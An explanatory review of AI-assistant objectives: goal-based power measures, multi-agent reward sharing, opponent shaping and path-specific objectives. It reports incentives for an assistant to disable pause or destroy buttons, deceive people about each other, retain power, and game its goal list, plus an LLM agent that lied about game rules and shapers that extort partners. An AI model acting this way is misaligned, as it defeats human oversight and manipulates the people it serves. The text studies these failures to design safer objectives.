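A goal is a set of states of the world, such as every state in which the person is in the garden. The assistant needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of how the person would behave if they had each goal. The person's capability for goal *g* in state *s* is 1 if *s* already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is

*C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × E[*C*(*s′*, *g*)]

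where *s′* is the next state, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Capability is 0 if everything ends before the person gets there. With γ at 0.9, a goal that the person will certainly reach in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or 0.73. The paper's axioms narrow down this formula but do not fully determine it, and the authors chose the simplest version that fits.

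Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The main axiom, a preference for reliability, requires the score to rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ (zeta) must be above 1. The logarithm comes from another axiom, that a person's total power across two unrelated situations should be the sum of their power in each.

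If we ignore delays, someone who can reach any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits, so a choice between two guaranteed outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses covers four outcomes, but the person can reach each one only half the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

In the earlier hallway example, a person who nearly always wants the left room still has 1 bit when both doors are unlocked, because the formula measures whether they could reach each room if they wanted it. The assistant gains nothing by making them hesitate or by talking them into the other room. Secretly swapping the rooms would lower its score, though it would not change either information-based measure.

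### Adding up people

The next formula turns everyone's individual power into a total:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The total is a sum over people, and ξ (xi) sets how much priority the least powerful get. The main axiom is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the total, as long as the transfer does not reverse their positions.

Suppose four people have 1 bit each and ξ is 2. Each contributes 2⁻², or a quarter, so the sum is 1 and *P* is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1. The other three still contribute more than 0, so the sum exceeds 1 and *P* falls no matter how powerful they become.

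With four other people, the protection fails. The sum starts at 1.25 and ends lower if each of the four rises above 2 bits, so the assistant would gain by taking away the fifth person's last choice. In general, ξ protects one person's last bit against gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. Protecting it against gains to eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33.

*P* also falls whenever the population grows, because each new person adds a positive term to the sum. One person with 1 bit gives a *P* of 2, and two such people give a *P* of 1. An assistant that could influence births would therefore have a reason to prevent them. The paper models a fixed population but anticipates problems of population ethics in very large settings.

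### Adding up time, and not maximising fully

Long-term power combines the totals at successive steps:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−η*P*ₜ))^ρ]

Here γ is the assistant's own discount factor, η (eta) sets its preference for steady power over time, and ρ (rho) sets its aversion to uncertainty. Over two steps, with no discounting and η and ρ both set to 1, 2 bits at each step gives an *L* of 1, while 0 bits followed by 4 gives −0.09.

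The main axiom at this stage is that delaying all goals equally should not change which future ranks higher. This leaves three possible formulas for time and three for uncertainty. One of the time formulas favours uneven power, and one of the uncertainty formulas favours uncertain power. The objective uses the versions that penalise these, so its caution is partly a design decision rather than a consequence of the axioms.

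The assistant then chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(*bQ*), where *Q* is the long-term power it expects after that action. With *b* at 5, an action that is 1 bit better is 32 times as likely. This rule deliberately stops short of full maximisation because the world model may be wrong and the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. The drawback is that many poor actions can together be more likely than the best one. If 100 actions are each 1 bit worse than the best, the assistant picks one of the 100 about 76% of the time.

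### How many options, and how many confirmations

More options don't always give a person more power, because people make mistakes. In the paper's model, someone choosing from *k* options picks the one they want with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Power is then highest at about

*k* = (*e*^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is 19 options:

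| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

An assistant that maximised information-based empowerment would keep adding options. This one stops at 19, but with that many the person gets the wrong result nearly half the time, which most people would not call helpful. The same problem occurs at other values of β. When ζ is 2, which the paper considers a natural choice, the best large menu always has an error rate near 50%. With β at 3, raising ζ to 5 shrinks the menu to five options and lets the person choose correctly 83% of the time.

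Mistakes also give the assistant a reason to check before it acts. Suppose a person wants task A or task B and gives the wrong command 10% of the time. The assistant acts only after *k* identical commands in a row, and starts again if they conflict. The person's capability is

*C* = γᵏ*p* / (1 − γᵏ*q*)

where *p* is the chance that all *k* commands are right and *q* is the chance that they conflict. With γ at 0.99, *C* is 0.891 for one command, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The assistant therefore asks for one confirmation. The 2025 version gave the answer as three commands because it left out the delay in the first round. A less patient person, with γ at 0.8, would do better if the assistant obeyed immediately.

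The same concern for later power makes the assistant withhold dangerous options. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, the assistant can offer a pill that causes a permanent coma to someone who could otherwise reach 100 goals. With a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step. Many people would welcome that caution about a coma, but the formula makes the assistant similarly cautious about any irreversible choice, including a decision to give away one's savings.

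### Why the assistant makes commitments

People can use an assistant better when they know how it will respond. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants either task A or task B and has two buttons. If the assistant commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a person who makes no mistakes can get either task, which scores 1 bit. If it simply does A, it satisfies one goal for certain, which scores 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person presses one at random and gets the task they want half the time. With ζ at 2, this scores −1 bit, so simply doing A scores higher than waiting for an uninformed choice.

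Labels help only if the person uses them well enough. Someone who presses the right button with probability *p* has log₂(2*p*²) bits, which is above 0 only when *p* exceeds 71%. If the person makes more mistakes than that, the assistant scores higher by picking a task and doing it itself. The objective can therefore reward replacing people who make many mistakes, although it also gives the assistant a reason to teach them to make fewer.

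The 2025 version encourages commitments by having the assistant assume that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. That version justifies the assumption by the incentive it creates, not by its realism. The 2026 paper proves a more general result for a single, perfectly rational person and an assistant that maximises fully. Committing in advance to the plan it would have followed anyway is never worse for the assistant than keeping its options open, provided that the person's goals do not depend on whether it commits. Real plans are often too complicated to explain, so the paper suggests a limited number of buttons, each triggering a plan that suits a group of similar goals.

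### Pausing and destroying the assistant

A working pause button gives the person another choice, which adds 1 bit to their power. But while the assistant is paused, the person loses its help. Let *d* be the number of bits that the help is worth, and let *p* be the chance at each step that the person will have it paused. If ξη is 1, the paper's definitions imply that the assistant leaves the button enabled when

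γ*p* < 1 / (2^*d* − 1)

Here are the limits when γ is 0.99:

| Help multiplies the number of reachable goals by | Bits of help | Assistant allows pausing if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Any value |
| 4 | 2 | 34% |
| 32 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |

Higher values of ξη make the limits stricter for any *d* above 1. The more useful the assistant thinks it is, the less willing it is to be paused. That is worrying because people may particularly need to pause an assistant that overestimates its own usefulness.

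The 2026 paper reaches the more optimistic conclusion that the assistant usually allows pausing. In its numerical example, the person's power is 100 with help and 90 without, and the limit on *p* is about 9%. But the proof gives these values in bits and then uses a formula that is correct only for numbers of goals. The 9% limit is right for a drop from 100 goals to 90, but for a drop from 100 bits to 90 it should be about 0.1%, as in the last row of the table.

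Destruction lowers the objective more because the help never comes back. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future steps together count as much as 100 present ones. Even when help only doubles the number of goals a person can reach, the assistant disables a destroy button if it expects the person to press it more than about once in 600 steps.

In the off-switch game, the assistant could learn from the person's decision whether its plan was good. Here, the assistant expects presses at a fixed rate whatever it does, so a press is not evidence that anything has gone wrong. The assistant values the button only as an additional option for the person.

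The paper suggests adding a small chance at every step that the assistant stops working, so that it plans for its own failure. It would then gain by making people less dependent on it. This could also make it more willing to be paused, since reducing the value of its help from 10 bits to 2 raises the limit from 0.1% to 34%. Another version adds a chance that the assistant becomes corrupted and starts minimising people's power. A destroy button would then have an obvious use if the corrupted assistant could not disable it, but the paper doesn't calculate whether the assistant would keep the button enabled.

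Both repairs seem worthwhile, but they depend on failure rates that designers have to choose. People may still become dependent if the rates are too low, and the assistant may withhold help that would be valuable while it works if they are too high. Neither repair makes the assistant treat an order to stop as a sign that its model is mistaken.

### When false beliefs raise the score

The assistant gains nothing by changing which goal a person has, but it can gain by changing what people believe about one another. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two people who each have one goal and must choose whether to insist or give way. The table shows each person's chance of success:

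| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First insists, second gives way | 1 | 1/3 |
| First gives way, second insists | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both give way | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Each person does best by giving way if they expect the other to insist, and by insisting if they expect the other to give way. When their expectations are correct, one insists and the other gives way. If the assistant makes each believe that the other will insist, both give way, which raises total power from −6.4 bits to −2.7 when ζ and ξ are 2. The scores are negative because neither person has another goal they could be sure of reaching.

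The formula leads to deception because beliefs affect it only through what people do, so their accuracy has no value of its own. The strong preference for equality adds to the incentive to deceive, since raising the weaker person's chance from 1/3 to 3/4 outweighs lowering the other's from 1 to 3/4.

The paper leaves open whether this is undesirable, because the assistant deceives people only when doing so raises their total power. That argument assumes the measure of total power is adequate, which is the point in question. The deception is also a form of steering, and it leaves one of the two people worse off.

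The proposed fix is a penalty on the difference between what people expect others to do and what the assistant predicts they will do. It would discourage this lie and encourage the assistant to share its predictions. However, someone has to choose its size, and a large enough gain in power could outweigh a small penalty. The penalty covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so the assistant could still mislead people about other facts or about itself. It could also reduce the penalty by pressing people to behave as others already expect. And if its predictions are wrong, the penalty encourages it to spread its mistakes.

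### Power the assistant keeps

The formula has no term for the assistant's own power, so the assistant can accumulate a lot of it by accident. Heitzig and Potham describe a series of boxes containing switches, where each switch controls some aspect of the world. Only the assistant can open the boxes, and fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels a person can read.

Suppose each box has ten switches, four of them readable. The assistant hands over those four and opens the next box, because handing over switches the person cannot use would only cause delay. After ten boxes, the person controls 40 switches and the assistant has kept 60. It has no reason to use those 60 unless that gives the person more power later, for instance if the next box opens only after the assistant has flipped its own switches. Something similar could happen in research if an AI made discoveries that only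 it could understand.

The paper calls it debatable whether this is a problem when people are gaining power too. It becomes one if a later failure makes the assistant use those 60 switches against people. The repair that accounts for possible corruption would help, because it would treat every switch the assistant kept as a possible source of harm.

Imperfect maximisation creates a related danger. If some switches could destroy the world, the assistant would have a small chance of flipping one. As such switches became more common, it would eventually do better to stop opening boxes. Lowering *b* would make it decide to stop sooner, but would also make it more likely to open another box by mistake. The paper proposes that the assistant plan as if its future choices will be less reliable than they really are.

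### Which goals to count

The scores depend on the list of goals. If the list splits "drink tea" into eight goals, one for each cup in the cupboard, tea counts for much more. An assistant that can influence the list could therefore raise its score without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant could manipulate the choice of goals and say they are working on a fix.

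The 2026 paper considers treating every state of the world as a possible goal, which would avoid the need for a separate list. But the formula also counts goals that come true regardless of what the person does. Someone who can only watch as the world passes through ten states in a fixed order has 3.2 bits of power when γ is 0.99 and ζ is 2. The 2025 version gives this person 0 bits if every possible course of events satisfies exactly one goal, but real goals often overlap. An assistant that cooks dinner and cleans the house could get credit for both goals even if the person had no say in either.

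One way to detect this is to compare success with chance, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do in a measure for monitoring deployed systems. The measure uses how often people reach the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals an average session satisfies. If people reach their goal 90% of the time and an average session satisfies one goal out of four, the measure is 1.37 bits. If every session satisfies all four goals, it is 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the measure as a reward, because training on a measurement corrupts it.

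The 2026 paper also suggests weighting the goals by the assistant's changing estimate of what the person wants. This would probably make the assistant more useful, but it would bring back the incentive to steer people towards easier goals.

The paper also suggests using long-term power as a limit instead of a target. The assistant would pursue its user's goals but avoid actions expected to lower humanity's long-term power below its present level. It would gain nothing by deceiving people to raise their power further, although it might still deceive them to stay within the limit.

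### Evidence so far

The only experiment is in the 2025 version. A simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who could not open a locked door. Every open square was a possible goal, and the robot did not know which one the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This confirms that the objective can produce useful help in a simple case, even when the robot doesn't know the person's goal. The grid had one person and one obvious obstacle, and the robot had no way to deceive anyone or disable an off switch, so the experiment could not test for the failures predicted in the paper.

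The August paper promises a companion paper with scalable methods and empirical tests, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. There also seems to be no independent critique, though the August paper calls for thorough outside testing. The November follow-up by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is not independent, because Heitzig co-wrote it. The follow-up does not claim that goal-based power is a safe objective on its own, and its guarantees apply to real people only as far as the assistant's model of them is accurate.

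## Artificial agents that share or shape each other's rewards

When the agent being helped is also artificial, researchers can add its payoff to the helper's reward. But that agent is often still learning, so the helper can also steer it by influencing what it learns.

### Adding a partner's payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Now give an agent a caring coefficient of *w*, so that its reward is its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's:

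| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + *w* |

Against a defector, cooperating is better once *w* exceeds 1/4. Against a cooperator, 3 + 3*w* must be at least 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3. At or above 2/3, cooperating is a best reply to either move, although at exactly 2/3 it only ties with defecting against a cooperator. With *w* at 1/2, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, so two such agents can settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and loses out to the other, which always defects.

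An agent with a high *w* is also easy to exploit. A selfish partner will defect and collect 5 while the agent gets 0. That may be acceptable for a helper whose only job is to serve the partner, but the pair's total is then 5 instead of 6.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this kind of sharing with groups of five agents. In the game Cleanup, an agent scores 1 for each apple it collects, but apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents pick too many. In both games, the group's total was highest when each agent added 0.85 times the others' rewards to its own, but the rewards were very unequal. In every Cleanup solution with a total above 20, at least one agent scored 0 or less.

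### Teams in which one agent stops learning

Many teams of artificial agents receive a single common reward. This can lead to an accidental form of replacing, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. One agent learns to do something useful, and training then discourages its partner's attempts to learn because they get in the way and lower the team's reward.

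Their example is a two-player football team rewarded for goals. If the better player scored from 30% of shots and the weaker one from 5% (invented numbers), each shot the weaker player took in the other's place would lose the team a quarter of a goal on average. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot, and never gets the practice that might have made it just as good.

A lazy agent can even raise the team's total reward. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, so more grew back for the others. Jaques and colleagues excluded those runs from their results because the high totals did not come from cooperation.

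Sunehag and colleagues' remedy, value decomposition, divides the credit for the common reward. Each agent has a neural network that scores its possible actions using only what that agent has observed. Training adjusts both networks so that their scores add up to a prediction of the team's future reward:

*Q*(team) ≈ *Q*₁(*h*₁, *a*₁) + *Q*₂(*h*₂, *a*₂)

Here *h* is what an agent has observed so far and *a* is its action. The networks receive no information about which agent earned which reward. But *Q*₁ depends only on what the first agent observes and does, so it comes to predict mainly the rewards that the first agent brings about. Each agent then picks the action that its own network scores highest, and together these choices also maximise the sum of the scores.

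The researchers tested value decomposition in small grid worlds. In one, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it delivered the object. An agent's score rose shortly before its own deliveries, which suggests the networks had learned to divide the credit sensibly. Across seven tasks, value decomposition did much better than separate learners trained on the team's reward, and better than a single controller choosing both agents' actions.

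It did not prevent laziness when the agents had to carry objects through one narrow corridor, unless they shared network weights. With shared weights, whatever one agent learns, the other learns too. According to *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021), the later method QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible, non-linear combination.

Value decomposition also leaves the team's goal unchanged, so if a team scores highest when one agent does everything, that is still the best solution. A designer who wants the weaker agent to become capable must reward that separately, as the tutoring studies did by testing the student model.

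### Rewarding influence itself

Jaques and colleagues' main proposal was to reward an agent for affecting what others do. The agent receives a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and an influence reward, which compares two predictions of another agent's next action. One prediction takes account of what the influencer actually did. The other averages over everything it might have done instead:

influence = Σ *p*(*x* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*x* | *a*) / *p*(*x*)]

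where *a* is the influencer's action, *x* is a possible action by the other agent, and *p*(*x*) is the averaged prediction.

Suppose an influencer is equally likely to walk towards the apples or stand still. If it walks, the other agent follows 90% of the time, and if it stands still, the other agent heads to the apples 10% of the time. Averaged over the influencer's two actions, the other agent's chance of heading to the apples is 50%, so the influencer's reward for walking is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. If the other agent ignored the influencer, the reward would be 0. Averaged over many steps, the reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which makes it a form of empowerment over another agent's behaviour. The reward does not depend on whether the other agent benefits.

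The researchers tried three versions, and these are the groups' final totals:

| Agents' reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Own apples, with a penalty for inequality (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, with access to the others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

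Every version beat agents rewarded only for their own apples, but none beat the earlier method in both games. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when there were apples to collect. Its movements therefore signaled apples that other agents could not see, so following it was useful.

In another test, one agent could free another from a box or keep eating apples. The first agent opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and in none without it. A trapped agent has few choices to influence, so here the reward happened to favour helping.

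Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest can fire a beam that takes 50 points from whoever it hits, and using it to drive others away would presumably count as influence too. The researchers consider messages safer because a listener trained only on its own reward can ignore any that don't help it. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so listeners would have learned to ignore a dishonest agent. The researchers caution that an agent may not benefit from honesty in a single encounter.

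### Paying the other agent

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents influence each other more directly, by adding to each other's rewards. In the two-player version of their Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, which opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Selfish agents never earned a positive total, because neither had a reason to pull the lever.

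Giving agents an ordinary "pay" action helped only sometimes. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour after many training updates, usually in a later episode, so the payer sees no benefit at the time. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate payment rule in four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each pays the other according to its current rule.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus the payments it received.
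3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each adjusts its payment rule to increase its own game reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

Pairs trained this way came close to the best possible total of 9. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

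The results were less equal when only one agent could pay the other. In the prisoner's dilemma tested, each agent got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got −3. The paying agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. Before payments, the partner received about −3, which was worse than if both had defected.

Whether this is a fair trade depends on what the payment is worth. If it were money, a payment of 1.5 would leave each side with −1.5, which is better than mutual defection. In the experiment, the payment was only a number added to the partner's training reward. If the partner's owner cared about the game's payoffs, they would find that it had learned to lose the game. Recipients also could not refuse a payment. Yang, Li and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others, and suggest drawing on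 research into reward tampering.

### Shaping how the other agent learns

An agent can influence its partner's learning through how it plays, without giving it extra reward. This is opponent shaping, which *LOQA* (2024) describes as steering the other agent throughout its learning process. The name is somewhat misleading, because the "opponent" can be a partner with partly shared interests.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, LOLA. Let *x* be the numbers that determine an agent's policy and *y* those that determine its partner's. An ordinary learner adjusts *x* to increase its own expected payoff, *V*₁(*x*, *y*), as if *y* were fixed. A LOLA agent adjusts *x* to increase

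*V*₁(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), where Δ*y* = η × (slope of *V*₂ with respect to *y*)

Δ*y* is the change the partner's next training step will make to raise its own payoff, *V*₂, and η is the size of that step. The slope depends on *x*, so the agent can choose behaviour that steers the partner's learning in a useful direction. For example, if the agent answers defection with defection, the partner's payoff rises as it learns to cooperate.

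In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Their play matched this strategy 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. They cooperated out of self-interest, since neither was rewarded for the other's payoff.

LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. This goes badly in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses a little. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), two LOLA agents averaged −86 in a version where a crash scored −100. An earlier paper, *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), had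 traced LOLA's failures to agents acting on the same expectation that the other agent will respond, and proposed a more stable variant.

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, treats each whole episode as a single move in a larger game. Between episodes, the partner learns and the shaper chooses its next policy. The shaper tries to maximise its total payoff over 100 episodes, and it doesn't need to know how the partner learns. These are the average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with the negative payoffs given above:

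| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA took the larger share against an ordinary learner, but both did better than two ordinary learners do against each other. M-FOS left its partner worse off than if the partner had always defected, which would have guaranteed it at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and a milder policy that kept the partner's cooperation from collapsing. The result against LOLA is less certain, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result. With the other training method, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA scored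 −1.02.

M-FOS, playing against a partner that always found its best reply, discovered a form of extortion that mathematicians first described in 2012. The extortioner ties the two payoffs together so that the partner gains by cooperating, but the extortioner gains more. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists this extortion and LOLA's tit-for-tat among results that surprised the researchers who obtained them.

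### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each gave its move as a single letter. The partner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated its own only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes as text, so it could learn how its play in one episode affected the partner's behaviour in the next.

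The researchers then used the same method with a different game or a different payoff for the shaper. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, but hunting hare is safer.

| Game | Shaper's reward | Without a shaper | Shaper | Partner |
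|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff, but 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Chicken | Own payoff | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | Own payoff | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the first two rows, the partner's outcome depended heavily on whose payoff the shaper maximised. When the shaper maximised its own, the partner ended up cooperating while the shaper nearly always defected. When mutual cooperation was worth 6 to the shaper, the same method taught the partner to cooperate and nearly tripled the partner's payoff. Without shaping, two ordinary learners still defected despite the higher reward. In the stag hunt, a selfish shaper also helped its partner, because the same outcome was best for both.

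The 6 is the sum of both players' payoffs, but the shaper gets credit for its partner's payoff only when both cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered always rewarding the shaper with the sum, but they point out that it would then cooperate while the partner defected, as with the high *w* in the first example. The partner would get 4 per round instead of 2.86, so the best outcome for the partner alone differs from the best outcome for the pair.

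The partner in the first row could have got at least 1 per round by always defecting, so the shaper could exploit it only because it learned poorly. It may have defected too rarely to discover the better option. Shapers did about as well against partners that started out less cooperative, but the study tested only one small model and games with two moves. Extra information about past play does not explain the shapers' results, because an ordinary learner given similar counts within each episode still ended in mutual defection.

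### Training language models to reciprocate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get cooperation without exploitation. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which of them values a coin at 10 and which at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. The pair does best, averaging 50 points each per round, if both are honest and the coins go to whoever values them more.

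Ordinary reinforcement learning led Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to play greedily in this game and two others. In Trust-and-Split, they sent each other accurate messages about their hands but then requested all the coins.

The researchers adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, *A*, is how much better it turned out than usual. Ordinary training reinforces an action at step *t* in proportion to the agent's own advantage, while Advantage Alignment uses

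*A*(own) + *w*ₜ × *A*(partner), where *w*ₜ = βγ Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*ₖ(own)

The sum covers earlier steps *k*, γ makes distant ones count for less, and β sets the strength of the effect. *w*ₜ resembles the *w* of the first example, but it depends on how the agent has been doing. It is positive if the agent has done well recently, so training reinforces actions that benefit the partner and the agent learns to return favours. After bad results *w*ₜ is negative, and the agent learns to retaliate because training reinforces actions that harm the partner.

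The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, over eight training runs:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
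| Advantage Alignment and summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents that shared rewards fully did best with each other and worst with a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did somewhat less well with each other but were better protected against greedy partners. They also took more than their share from partners that always cooperated, as expected, since the method ultimately serves the agent's own payoff. A person who trusts an assistant and rarely checks its work is in a similar position to those partners.

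The method failed in two of the eight runs, which ended in greedy behavior. Three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a company would rarely have for a competitor's agent.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against fixed opponents. One agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly. It did this partly by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Agents trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate instead, because that model retaliated when they were greedy.

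Cooperation can also develop without a special shaping rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against a varied pool of simple players learned to adapt within a single episode to whichever player they met, without any change to their parameters. Another agent could then learn to extort them by exploiting this adaptation. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained against a mixture of simple players and other learners went through the same process and ended up cooperating.

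## Rewards that leave out effects passing through the person

Most of the remedies described so far change how designers measure success or whose success counts. A more general approach keeps the success reward but gives the helper no credit for any reward it gains by changing the person. This requires designers to separate the helper's effects on the reward that pass through the person's preferences from its other effects on the reward.

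### Finding control incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a node for the AI's decision, one or more nodes for its reward, and further nodes for other features of the situation. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the earlier Latin example, three routes lead from the helper's message to its reward:

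- message → the person's skill → success → reward;
- message → a finished translation → success → reward;
- message → the passage the person wants to translate → success → reward.

Coaching takes the top route, doing the task takes the middle one, and steering takes the bottom one.

The researchers prove that an AI can have a control incentive over a variable only if some path runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. What the person wanted before the conversation may affect their success, but the AI's messages can't change it, so the AI has no control incentive over it. Likewise, in an assistance game, no arrow leads into θ, which describes what the person wants.

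If no such route exists, there is no control incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is a route, the incentive exists for some possible numbers but perhaps not for the actual ones. For example, persuasion would not increase the AI's reward if the person translated easy passages no better than difficult ones. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* shows that intention has the same graphical criteria, so removing every route through a variable also rules out changing it intentionally, in that paper's sense.

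Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts can change the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system still gains by choosing posts that suit those preferences, but changing the real user's opinions no longer affects its reward.

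This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. A model trained on people who had already read a series of posts could learn the effects of those posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered individually. Meta's model for predicting hearts could have had the same problem, because it learned from hearts people gave after any flattery had already influenced them.

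### Scoring the helper as if the person had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political views are an example, since there may be no acceptable ranking of them for a designer to write down. The method has four steps:

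1. Mark the delicate variable, *Z*. For a helper, this could be the person's preferences.
2. Choose a default action, *ā*, such as saying nothing.
3. Estimate the value that *Z* would have had after the default action.
4. Score each action the helper might take as if *Z* had that value, while letting the action have all its other effects.

An ordinary reward scores action *a* by *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is the value of *Z* that results from *a*. A path-specific objective instead uses *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)), where *ā* is a fixed action, so the helper's action can't affect the reward through *Z*.

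In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If designers mark the person's position as delicate, and the scoring treats the person as still on the path even after a push, the agent gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way.

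The agent can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues consider an agent that acts at random one time in ten and so may push the person into the river by accident. If it does, it takes the short way at its next decision, because the person is already in the river. A helper trained like this would also adapt if someone changed their mind for their own reasons, as long as the designers updated the held value before each decision.

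### Applying the method to the coaching example

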